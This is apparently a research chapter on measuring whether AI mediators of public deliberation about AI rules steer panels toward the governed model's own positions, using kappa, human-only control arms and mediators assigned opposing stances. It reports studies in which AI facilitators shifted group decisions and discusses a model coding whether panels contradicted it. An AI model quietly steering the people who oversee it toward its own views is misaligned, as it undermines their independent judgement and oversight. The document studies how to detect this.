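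One workable test counts a stricter or looser norm as a contradiction if there is a realistic request on which an assistant could not follow both the norm and the model's position. The panel's adults-only norm contradicts the model by this test, because a fifteen-year-old might ask. A norm on a matter where the model has no position does not count. The test may be too generous, because a panel could score a contradiction by adding a trivial condition to everything the mediator wrote. It is safer to publish two rates, one that counts only opposite answers and a wider one that also counts stricter and looser answers.

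Numerical scales can record degree, but averaging the answers can exaggerate the difference between a panel and a model. On 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered repeatedly, its answers fell outside the range of national averages across all 90 countries in Pourdavood's data. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A yes-or-no score would treat Claude and that country as agreeing. Many people in that country presumably also answered 10, but a country can average 10 only if every respondent does, so an average will nearly always look more moderate than a single firm answer. Organisers who compare a panel with a model on a scale should therefore look at the spread or median of the participants' answers as well as the average.

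### Matching principles written in free text

Scoring gets much harder when the panel writes its own principles. For example, Anthropic published two lists in 2023, one from members of the public and one from the company. Both contain a principle against threatening humanity, in nearly the same words, and any coder would call that a match. But the public list also favours the response with the "least jealousy towards humans", and the company's favours responses that avoid implying any desire or emotion. One coder could call these the same idea, because a system without emotions can't be jealous. Another could call them different, because the public was worried about hostility and the company about pretending to be human.

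Matching principles by topic can also hide a contradiction. One public principle is to be open and go along with questions "without filter", while one of the company's is to choose whatever would be least objectionable if shared with children. A coder might label both "appropriate content" and count an overlap, even though they conflict.

With this much room for judgement, a coder who hopes to find an independent panel will probably find one. Organisers should therefore use at least two human coders who don't know what the model answered or whether the panel had AI help. Each coder reads only the panel's document and answers the organisers' 40 questions as the document implies, with "can't tell" as an option. The organisers then compare these answers with the model's record. They should also publish how often the coders agreed before discussing the difficult cases. An AI coder is a worse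 choice here than for sorting the model's replies, especially if it is the governed model, which would then decide whether the panel had contradicted it.

Yes-or-no questions put directly to the panel avoid all of this, but the panel can then contradict the model only on questions the organisers chose. If the panel's main complaint is about something they didn't ask, the score won't reflect it.

### Correcting for chance

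Suppose the organisers in the running example apply the recording procedure. The model has no stable answer to some of their original questions, so they replace those with spares to which it does. On the final list of 40 questions, the model answers yes to 28 and the panel answers yes to 26.

| | Panel says yes | Panel says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Model says no | 2 | 10 | 12 |
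| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

They agree on 24 + 10 = 34 questions, or 85%, and the divergence rate is 15%. Both say yes to most questions, however, so they would often agree even if the panel paid no attention to what the questions were about. A panel that said yes at random 65% of the time would agree with this model on

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

of the questions on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance actually occurred:

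κ = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. A panel that said yes to everything would have a kappa of 0, even though it would agree with this model 70% of the time.

Kappa is sensitive to the mix of questions. If the model and the panel each said yes to 37 of the 40 questions and still agreed on 34, chance agreement would be 86% and kappa would be about −0.08. Both would have given the same answer to nearly every question, so the 85% agreement would be almost uninformative. Organisers can prevent this by choosing questions on which the model's answers are fairly evenly split. Forty questions also give only a rough estimate. In the original example, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.41 to 0.91.

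"Chance" here means only that the panel answers at its usual rate regardless of the question, so kappa doesn't correct for agreement that arises because two careful judges weighed the same arguments. A panel that copies the mediator and a panel that finds the model right every time on the merits would both score 1. Kappa also ignores the direction of disagreement. In the example, the panel said no four times where the model said yes, and yes twice where the model said no. If all four of those no answers concern the assistant telling users what they want to hear, that pattern is probably more useful to the company than kappa. If the panel also attached conditions to 5 of the 34 shared answers, the wider divergence rate would be 11/40, or 27.5%.

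### Collective Constitutional AI

Two AI companies have published comparisons between the public's views and their own rules. Anthropic made the earlier one in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

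The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Software divided the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other, so a statement needed support from both groups to get through. A statement with 85% support in both groups would score 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, almost exactly the cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles the company used to train Claude. After merging similar statements and rewording them as training instructions, they had 75 public principles to compare with the company's 58.

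The researchers independently gave each principle a label of one or two words, identified the overlaps and settled borderline cases by consensus. In one borderline case, they counted a public principle against sexual harassment as overlapping with a company principle against "harassing" responses. They found that roughly 50% of the concepts overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour where the company listed bad behaviour to avoid.

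This does not mean that the divergence rate is 50%. One of the public principles without a close match favours responses that are adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's list has no specific principle on accessibility, but nothing suggests that the company would object to this one, so its constitution counts as silent under the terms set out above.

The procedure also made contradictions hard to find. The cut-off excluded statements that divided the two groups, which are the most likely to conflict with any given set of rules. The moderators removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not make the model do so. The researchers also began the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven directly inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this made little difference, since only the earliest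 voters were especially likely to see these statements. That is plausible, but any of the seven that reached the final list would count as overlap with the constitution that inspired it.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on published rules alone as the prior position. The researchers trained two models identically except for the constitution. Although only about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, human raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. The models did differ on particular questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why it was real, and the one with the company's constitution refused to answer. Comparing the constitutions would not have revealed either the general similarity or this difference.

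The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic moved away from training Claude on a simple list. Its new constitution is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do, so it would be even harder to compare with a list of public statements.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

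OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes how the company tested its rules on specific cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 user requests. For every request, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. They did not review the Model Spec itself.

AI systems produced much of the material in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The requests were synthetic and covered parts of the Model Spec on which people could reasonably differ, such as fairness, erotica and political manipulation. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A model generated different views of the ideal reply, and then replies to suit each view.

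OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, rank the same replies by applying the rules in the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

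How impressive 80% is depends on what it counts. Guessing would produce 50% if the figure is the share of pairs of replies that a person and the ranker put in the same order, but 25% if it is the share of first choices in common. The choice of measure also mattered in a later experiment with the same requests, in which Hitzig and colleagues scored new replies using criteria that the participants had written, and 982 people then ranked those replies. The scores matched an individual's preference for a little over 60% of pairs, and matched everyone's combined ranking for about 75%.

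A more serious difficulty is that the ranker's earlier training probably affects how it interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that it had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, and gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could lead to quite different rankings. Where the text is vague, the ranker may favour what people usually like and agree with the participants for that reason. Some of the 80% agreement could therefore come from the ranker's training instead of the Model Spec. Running the ranker again without the document would give some idea of how much. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the rules would account for very little of the agreement.

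OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the rules closer to the participants' views. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed amendments and kept those that made the ranker agree with people more often. In the other, a researcher proposed amendments based on the participants' choices and explanations. OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

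One adopted change concerned political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" and the new text allows content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. The October 2025 Model Spec contains the new wording, which clarifies a permission the old text already gave in looser terms.

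OpenAI did not adopt two proposals to loosen its rules. Many participants wanted the assistant to produce political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI kept its ban because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its existing intentions but first needed more research and better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions. On erotica, the participants disagreed with the assistant's current rules but agreed with the company's stated intentions, so the score would depend on which of the two the organisers had recorded as the prior position.

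The participants did contradict the rules on political targeting, and OpenAI overruled them. A divergence rate would record the contradiction but not whether it had any effect. OpenAI's reason deserves some weight, because people who judge one reply at a time have little reason to think about millions of targeted messages. A panel that met to discuss the question could have heard that argument and decided whether it was convincing.

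### Why 50% and 80% cannot be compared

The 50% and 80% figures measure different things, so they can't show whether OpenAI's rules are closer to public opinion than Anthropic's were. The 50% is the share of concepts that matched between two lists of principles, whereas the 80% concerns how people ranked concrete replies. Two people can rank replies in the same order for reasons that would be listed as quite different principles. Members of the public wrote most of the statements in the Anthropic study, while OpenAI chose the requests in its study and deliberately favoured subjective ones. Researchers matched the concepts in the Anthropic study, and a language model applied the rules in the OpenAI study. The studies also drew their participants from different populations.

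Kappa can't put the ranking and overlap figures on a common scale, because rankings have a chance level and the overlap between two lists of principles has no obvious one. The overlap percentage also depends on which list is the denominator. If 37 public principles each matched a different company principle, the overlap would be 49% of the public list and 64% of the company's.

Neither study tested a mediator's influence. Anthropic's participants voted on statements but had no discussion that an AI system could have led, and the software that grouped their votes had no position on chatbots. In OpenAI's study, models wrote the replies, stood in for the rules and drafted some of the amendments, so a model's views could have affected the result in several ways. But every participant worked with material produced in the same way. To find out whether the models' views had an effect, OpenAI would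 have had to give comparable groups material that favoured different positions, or give some groups material that people had written.

### Consultations since 2025

Later consultations, such as the November 2025 forum on AI agents, have come closer to real deliberation but still lack this comparison. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and that they preferred agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it rather than guessing from location or language. A company could easily check its own model against either norm, but neither Meta nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports any comparison with what a model had said or done beforehand.

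The Lab has announced a larger forum for 2026 with more companies. Deliberative polls are unusually easy to score because participants answer set questions, so nobody has to match one text with another. Each company could run the same questionnaire through its model before the participants meet, which would cost very little compared with recruiting hundreds of people.

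## Comparing AI-mediated panels with human-only panels

Kappa can't show whether a panel that agrees with the model on 34 of 40 questions deferred to the mediator or judged the questions for itself. To find out, the organisers need to know how often a similar panel would have agreed with the model without AI help, and a human-only panel provides an estimate. Excess agreement is the difference between the two rates:

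share of questions on which mediated panels agree with the model − share on which human-only panels agree with it.

If AI-mediated and human-only panels both agree with the model 85% of the time, the excess is zero, and the high agreement is no evidence that the mediator moved the panel towards the model. If human-only panels instead agree with the model only 60% of the time, the excess is 25 percentage points, which needs an explanation.

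### Three arms, assigned at random

A good comparison has at least three versions of the procedure, or arms: panels with no facilitator, panels with a human facilitator and panels with an AI mediator. All panels get the same questions, briefing and time.

| Arms compared | Where a difference could come from |
|---|---|
| Human facilitator and no facilitator | Having anyone keep order, draw out quiet members and sum up |
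| AI mediator and no facilitator | The same things, plus anything particular to the AI, including its views |
| AI mediator and human facilitator | The AI's views, style or speed, participants' attitudes to AI, or the views and habits of the human facilitators |

Citizens' assemblies normally have human facilitators, so panels with a human facilitator are the natural control for excess agreement. The organisers should use several facilitators, or one person's opinions will influence every panel in the control arm.

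Participants shouldn't choose which arm of the study they join. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which some respondents read about deliberation run by AI and others about deliberation run by people. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. People who volunteered for an AI-mediated panel would therefore probably be unusually friendly to AI, and might agree with the model before anyone had spoken. The organisers can avoid this by recruiting one pool of people, asking everyone to consent to any of the arms, and only then assigning them at random.

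Dropout can undo the random draw if people who dislike AI leave once they meet the mediator, so the organisers should report losses separately for each arm. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) does this for an experiment with four arms. The researchers excluded 15 groups with a human facilitator for being incomplete or nearly silent, and 7 groups in each of the other arms. The difference was not statistically significant, and groups with a human facilitator had an extra member who could drop out.

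The AI and human facilitators in the same experiment received the same core instructions, but they also differed in how they communicated. The human facilitators sent 9 messages on average, of about 9 words each, while the AI sent 7 messages of about 79 words. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, and the humans did so in 25% of theirs. If panels with an AI mediator agree with the model more often, the reason could be the opinions in its messages or the amount it writes.

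A fourth arm, in which software manages the discussion but drafts nothing, could help separate these explanations. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial of such software by Grönlund and others. Organisers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's automated platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal mostly confirmed the result under harder technical conditions. These results suggest that automated turn-taking alone has little effect on opinions, so any large effect of an AI mediator more likely comes from what it writes. However, neither trial compared opinions with a model's position.

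### The running example with a control

Suppose the organisers also run a human-only panel with a human facilitator, and it agrees with the model on 31 of the same 40 questions.

| | Human-only panel agrees with model | Human-only panel contradicts model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated panel agrees with model | 29 | 5 | 34 |
| Mediated panel contradicts model | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

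Excess agreement is 85% − 77.5% = 7.5 percentage points. On 33 of the questions the two panels gave the same answer, so only the other seven can reveal a difference between them. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses just those seven. If mediation makes no difference, each of them is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of five or more heads in seven tosses is

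(21 + 7 + 1) / 128 ≈ 0.23.

The organisers should double this probability, since a gap in the opposite direction would have been just as notable. That gives p ≈ 0.45, so a split at least this uneven would happen by chance almost half the time. A split of six to one would have given p ≈ 0.13. Only seven to none would have met the usual 5% threshold, with p ≈ 0.02.

The result doesn't rule out influence by the mediator either. An approximate 95% interval for the excess runs from −5 to +20 points, so the data are compatible with both no influence and a large influence. Forty questions are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and the organisers should calculate how many they need before they start.

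McNemar's test also treats the 40 answers as independent, although the same people gave all of them. One eloquent participant who trusts the assistant could influence several answers. With only one panel in each arm, the comparison cannot separate that participant's effect from the mediator's.

### How much human-only panels differ from one another

Any two panels might normally differ on seven answers out of 40, with or without AI. To find out, the organisers need to run several human-only panels on the same questions. Such repeats are rare, and Morrell, Johnson and Black (2022) say in *Mini-Public Replication* that deliberation researchers have made too little use of replication.

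Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, describe one of the closer cases. They held three citizens' juries in Scotland at about the same time, using the same format and the same question about the principles for deciding on windfarms. One jury met near an existing windfarm, one near a planned one, and one where there was none. Questionnaires at four points showed that the information phase consistently changed opinions the most, but the size and direction of the changes depended on who was on the jury. Because the researchers chose the places for their differences, the juries probably varied more than three drawn from one pool would have. The study is a good reason not to recruit an AI-mediated panel in one town and its human-only control in another.

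Even a panel of the same people may not reach the same decision twice. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened online juries on similar cases, changing the members' pseudonyms so that they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. This is reassuring, because the researchers had expected group discussion to make decisions more erratic, but it doesn't show how far a jury of different people would agree with the original one.

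Short experiments with many small groups give a rough idea of how much results can differ from one group to the next. Alsobay and colleagues gave the same facts to 70 groups that had no facilitator, and 31% of them chose the best option. If we drew two of those groups at random, exactly one would have chosen it about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Those groups had five members, ten minutes and a puzzle designed to mislead them, so results should vary less between panels of sixty with a whole weekend, but we can't assume that they wouldn't vary at all.

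Suppose the organisers run four panels in each arm. The human-only panels agree with the model on 27, 30, 32 and 35 questions, and the mediated panels on 31, 33, 35 and 37. The averages are still 31 and 34, but the two sets overlap. There are 70 ways to divide these eight scores into two sets of four, and 16 of them produce a gap of at least three questions in either direction. If mediation made no difference, the random draw would produce such a gap 16/70, or 23%, of the time. This calculation treats the panel as the unit because the organisers assigned whole panels to the arms and members of a panel influence one another.

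### Charity allocations that moved while consensus did not

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, found that AI facilitators can shift what groups decide. In the study, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and divided the budget again. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more weight in the final donation, so everyone had a reason to converge.

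The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three different models and had no human-only rounds. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one human-only round, with no facilitator, and two rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, in random order. In one of the Gemini rounds the model summarised the discussion, and in the other it stepped in when it detected a common failing, such as agreement without reasons. Because every group went through all three conditions, differences between groups affected the comparison less than they would have with separate panels.

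Neither facilitator significantly changed the level of consensus, which had little room to rise because at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with the maximum score. But the Global Fund for Women's share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that looked for failings than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and to introduce no ideas of their own.

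Parisi and colleagues suggest that this happened because facilitators restated participants' proposals. The transcripts show them repeating proposed splits, which can make an unusual suggestion the starting point from which everyone else adjusts. In one group from the first study, a participant proposed 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for an orphans' charity, while another had given everything to the animals. The facilitator repeated both proposals and pointed out that the second might leave the orphans with nothing. It later asked whether the group would accept 50/50/0, and the group did. By then, the first participant had offered to give everything to the animals, so the group may have reached that split anyway.

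The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit perfectly, because the larger shift came from the facilitator that wasn't designed to summarise and wrote fewer words per round. An experiment could test the explanation directly by having the facilitator repeat proposals in some groups but not in others.

The finding is also exploratory. The main planned outcome was consensus, and the study's size was chosen for that. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, some of which might look striking by chance. Both shifts had p-values below 0.001, which would remain significant after the usual correction for 18 comparisons, so chance is not a very good explanation. A repeat study with the direction of the shifts predicted beforehand would still be much more convincing.

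The study had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether the shift is specific to AI. A person who kept repeating other people's numbers might have had the same effect.

The study also cannot show whether the groups moved towards the model's position, because the researchers never asked Gemini how it would divide the money. They call the effect "algorithmic steering", but they measured its direction only relative to groups without a facilitator. Gemini might have favoured the Global Fund for Women and still lowered the charity's share as facilitator. The missing comparison would be easy to make. Nine charities form 84 possible sets of three, and a researcher could ask the same version of Gemini to divide the money within each set many times. There would be excess agreement, measured in money, if the facilitated groups ended closer to Gemini's own splits than the unfacilitated groups did.

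Asking the participants would not have revealed the shift. They tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator, and many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than in the rounds without one.

### Facilitators who don't know the answer

Alsobay and colleagues did include human facilitators. They asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which researchers divide the facts among members so that the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Each member's facts favoured Myloria, but the combined facts favoured Eldoron. Groups had either no help, a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator.

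Groups with the AI mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the AI groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But the AI groups did not make better decisions. Eldoron won in 31% of groups without help, 21% with the message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the AI. These differences are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.42).

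The AI may still have had a substantial effect on decisions. With 70 groups in each of these two arms, the gap between 23% and 31% has a 95% interval of roughly −23 to +7 points. The experiment also provides little evidence about mediators with opinions, because neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o received any facts about the cities that would give them a basis for preferring one. An assistant that mediates a discussion of its own conduct may have reason to prefer a particular outcome.

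A newer experiment did find an effect. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a similar puzzle about hiring. OpenAI's GPT-5 stepped in only when it judged that this would help, by summarising the discussion, prompting quiet members or arguing for an alternative when a group was agreeing too fast. Some groups shared one facilitator, and in others each member had a private one. Both arrangements raised the share of groups that agreed on the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, although GPT-5 had not been told who that was.

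The two tasks differed in ways that may explain the contrast. In the hiring puzzle, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so no group began with everyone leaning towards the same wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with AI help were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may come from greater readiness to agree rather than better judgement. The study did not include a human facilitator for comparison.

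The result implies that mediation can produce excess agreement by helping people find a good answer that the model has also found. Suppose GPT-5 had been given all the facts beforehand, in a separate conversation, and its choice of the best candidate had been recorded as its prior position. The groups with AI help would then have agreed with the model 24 points more often than the others, even though the facilitator in the chat had no information about that choice. A comparison with a human facilitator who used the same techniques would show how much of the excess came from the techniques. A more direct test is to change the mediator's position and see whether the groups' conclusions change with it.

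### AI help before the discussion

An AI system can also influence a panel before its members meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own views and imagine their opponents' reasoning. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then met in groups of three to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police.

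The writing arm separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of stopping to think. Discussions that followed use of the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than those in either of the other arms. The same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, which is a concern, though the researchers checked the scores against another Google model and against human judgements of 108 messages.

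The study's opinion results show why a control is necessary. Participants moved about a third of a point on a seven-point scale against facial recognition and against the work requirements. The direction of change did not differ between the arms, and neither did the total amount, which was 0.73 points after the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. If everybody had talked to the chatbot first, a critic could reasonably have blamed it for the shift.

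The groups differed in when people changed their ratings. During the seven minutes, 30% of the chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then moved more during the group discussion. The first poll has to come before any contact with AI, because a poll taken after the chatbot session would have missed the early changes and so underestimated how much the chatbot users moved.

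Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people. The evidence supports this for average opinions on three policies and for this chatbot, which had instructions to be neutral. But the study didn't compare the shifts in opinion with Gemma's own position on the policies, so it doesn't measure excess agreement.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on AI mediation, which tested the Habermas Machine on thousands of people in the United Kingdom. The system is built on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old, but the experiments' procedure and controls are still instructive.

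Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. Participants rated and ranked the statements they received, then wrote criticisms of the winner.
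5. The system wrote revised statements in light of the criticisms, and the participants voted again.

In their later paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election in the third step did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. The election also limits how far the system can push a view, because a draft has to appeal to the members to win. But the winner can only come from the drafts entered in the election, so if they all lean the same way, the winner will too.

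The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member wrote a statement for the others, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The system wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more after the analysis controlled for length.

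The study compared the AI's and the human mediator's statements without a separate arm for each. Everyone read both statements in every round, so the study cannot show whether a group with only a human mediator would have reached a different conclusion. The human mediators were not professionals, and participants had no chance to criticise a human draft and see it revised. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds that the human mediator won, which suggests that much of the convergence came from the procedure.

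In another comparison, 372 people rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements. Agreement within these groups did not change, whereas in the main experiments it rose by about 8 points, measured as the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. Reading other people's views was therefore not enough to bring a group together. But the researchers recruited these participants as an additional cohort, and the participants never talked to one another, so the comparison controlled for exposure to opinions and did not test a human-only panel.

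The researchers also looked for bias. In spring 2023 they held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and on five of them opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups, which a biased mediator could have caused. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make entry easier for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%.

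To check whether slanted statements caused the shifts, the researchers scored each opinion and statement by how far it leaned towards agreeing with the proposal. They then calculated the fraction of the statements each group saw that leaned further towards agreement than the group's median opinion. If slanted statements were moving people, groups that saw a larger fraction of them should have moved further. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant (b = 0.11, standard error 0.07, P = 0.152), and the paper concludes that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts.

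That conclusion is too strong. The interval around the estimate runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so a real effect is quite possible. The scores assigned to people's written opinions were also imprecise, correlating at only 0.64 with the ratings those people gave. Random error of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

Even a precise null result would not have answered the question about the model's views, because the test compared the statements with the group's opinions, not with the model's own position. Suppose the model favoured smaller prisons. It could have written statements that matched the group's median opinion but gave the best arguments for release and the weakest ones against it. People might then have moved towards the model's view even though the bias score was neutral. A slant equally strong in every group would also be hard to detect, since the test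 relies on differences between groups.

The researchers could have asked the underlying model all nine questions in advance and counted how many of the five shifts were toward its answers. They would also have needed human-only groups to discuss the same questions, because informed people might have shifted the same way without any AI.

### Human-only panels that aren't free of AI

Human-only panels may not be free of AI, because a participant in an online session can ask a chatbot the question in another window and paste the answer into the discussion. The comparison so far leaves out this possibility.

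One transcript that Parisi and colleagues published suggests that a participant may have used a chatbot. Less than a minute into a discussion full of short, casual messages, a participant called Gorilla posted a polished paragraph recommending a 40/30/30 split, with a reason for each charity. Gorilla's next message was "Guy how about this". Another member had wanted to give 70% to the first charity, but the group settled on 40/30/30. Gorilla may have written the paragraph carefully in advance. This group had an AI facilitator, but the same thing could happen in a control group, where a single chatbot answer could decide the result.

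If human-only panels secretly consult the model, the two arms become more alike and the comparison understates the mediator's influence. Suppose the true excess agreement is 15 points, but half of the human-only panels consult the model so heavily that they behave like mediated ones. The organisers would then observe an excess of only 7.5 points. A small excess can therefore mean either that the mediator has little influence or that the human-only panels used the model.

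AI's influence can also carry over from one round of an experiment to another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites research by Yakura, Riedl and others in which AI influenced how people later spoke to one another and what they paid attention to. In the charity experiment, two-thirds of the rounds without a facilitator would on average have come after at least one round with an AI facilitator, so participants could have brought habits from the earlier rounds. Using separate groups for each arm avoids this but requires more people.

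Opinions that people absorbed from AI before the session, as in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled, are harder to deal with. Random assignment spreads the people who hold them evenly across the arms, which keeps the comparison fair but also removes the effect of their earlier exposure from the result. Excess agreement therefore measures only what the mediator adds during the procedure. If the mediated and human-only panels both agree with the model 95% of the time, excess agreement is zero, even if everyone learned their answers from the model the year before.

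### Keeping AI out of the control

Secret AI use during a session is the easiest problem to reduce. Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying from the briefing, partly to stop participants from pasting it into an outside chatbot, but a determined participant could still have photographed the screen. Meeting in person under supervision, with phones put away, is more reliable, but it adds the travel and venue costs that online panels avoid. If an assembly lasts several days, participants could also use AI when they go home at night.

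Organisers should supervise every arm; otherwise they would be comparing settings as well as mediators. Gelauff and colleagues note that people who meet in person get to know one another over coffee and meals, which the researchers have not managed to reproduce online. Such conversations might weaken a mediator's influence. A well-controlled result from a supervised in-person panel may therefore not carry over to the cheap online panels for which AI mediation is most attractive.

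Recruiting people who seldom use chatbots only partly addresses the influence AI had on panelists before the panel. Such people are unusual and becoming more so, and they probably differ from regular users in age, education and attitudes to technology. If they agree with the model less, those differences could be the reason. Regular users might also have agreed with the model before they used it, since people may prefer an assistant that shares their outlook. And even people who have never used a chatbot read text written by AI and talk to friends who use it.

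It would be better to recruit low-exposure participants alongside heavy users and randomly assign people from both groups to mediated and human-only panels. The organisers can then check whether the mediator increases agreement more among people with little exposure than among heavy users. Parisi and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that they had used AI for tasks such as writing messages or resolving conflicts, and the average answer was 3.6 out of 5. Panel organisers should ask a more specific question before the panel starts, about whether participants have discussed the agenda topics with a chatbot.

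Deliberative polls held before chatbots became common are the only controls certain to be free of chatbot influence. Gelauff and colleagues report that Fishkin's centre at Stanford organised more than 50 in-person polls between 1990 and 2017, and a benchmark built on such polls can test whether models predict what people conclude after discussion. But these polls have serious gaps as controls for a new panel. They covered topics such as energy policy in Texas and constitutional change in Mongolia, not questions about AI behaviour such as whether an assistant should pretend to be someone's dead father. Opinions on the old topics may also have changed since then for reasons unrelated to AI. Finally, the model's training data may have included the published results, so its agreement with an old poll could reflect memorisation.

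## Changing the mediator's position to see whether the outcome follows

Human-only panels are hard to keep free of AI, and even a clean comparison with them can't separate the effect of a mediator's opinions from the effect of its techniques. Organisers can avoid both problems by comparing AI-mediated panels with one another. They assign participants to panels at random and give every panel the same mediator with the same instructions, except for one passage that makes the mediator favour a norm in half of the panels and oppose it in the other half. Both arms get the same help with the discussion and should contain similar numbers of heavy AI users, so if their conclusions differ by more than chance would explain, the mediator's position is the likely cause.

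### An example with 120 panels

Suppose the norm is that the assistant should warn a user about his business plan even if he asked only for help with spelling. With a mediator that favours the norm, 42 of 60 panels endorse it (70%). With one that opposes it, 33 of 60 do (55%). The mediator's influence is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 60 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 60) ≈ 0.087,

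so a 95% interval runs from about −2 to 32 points.

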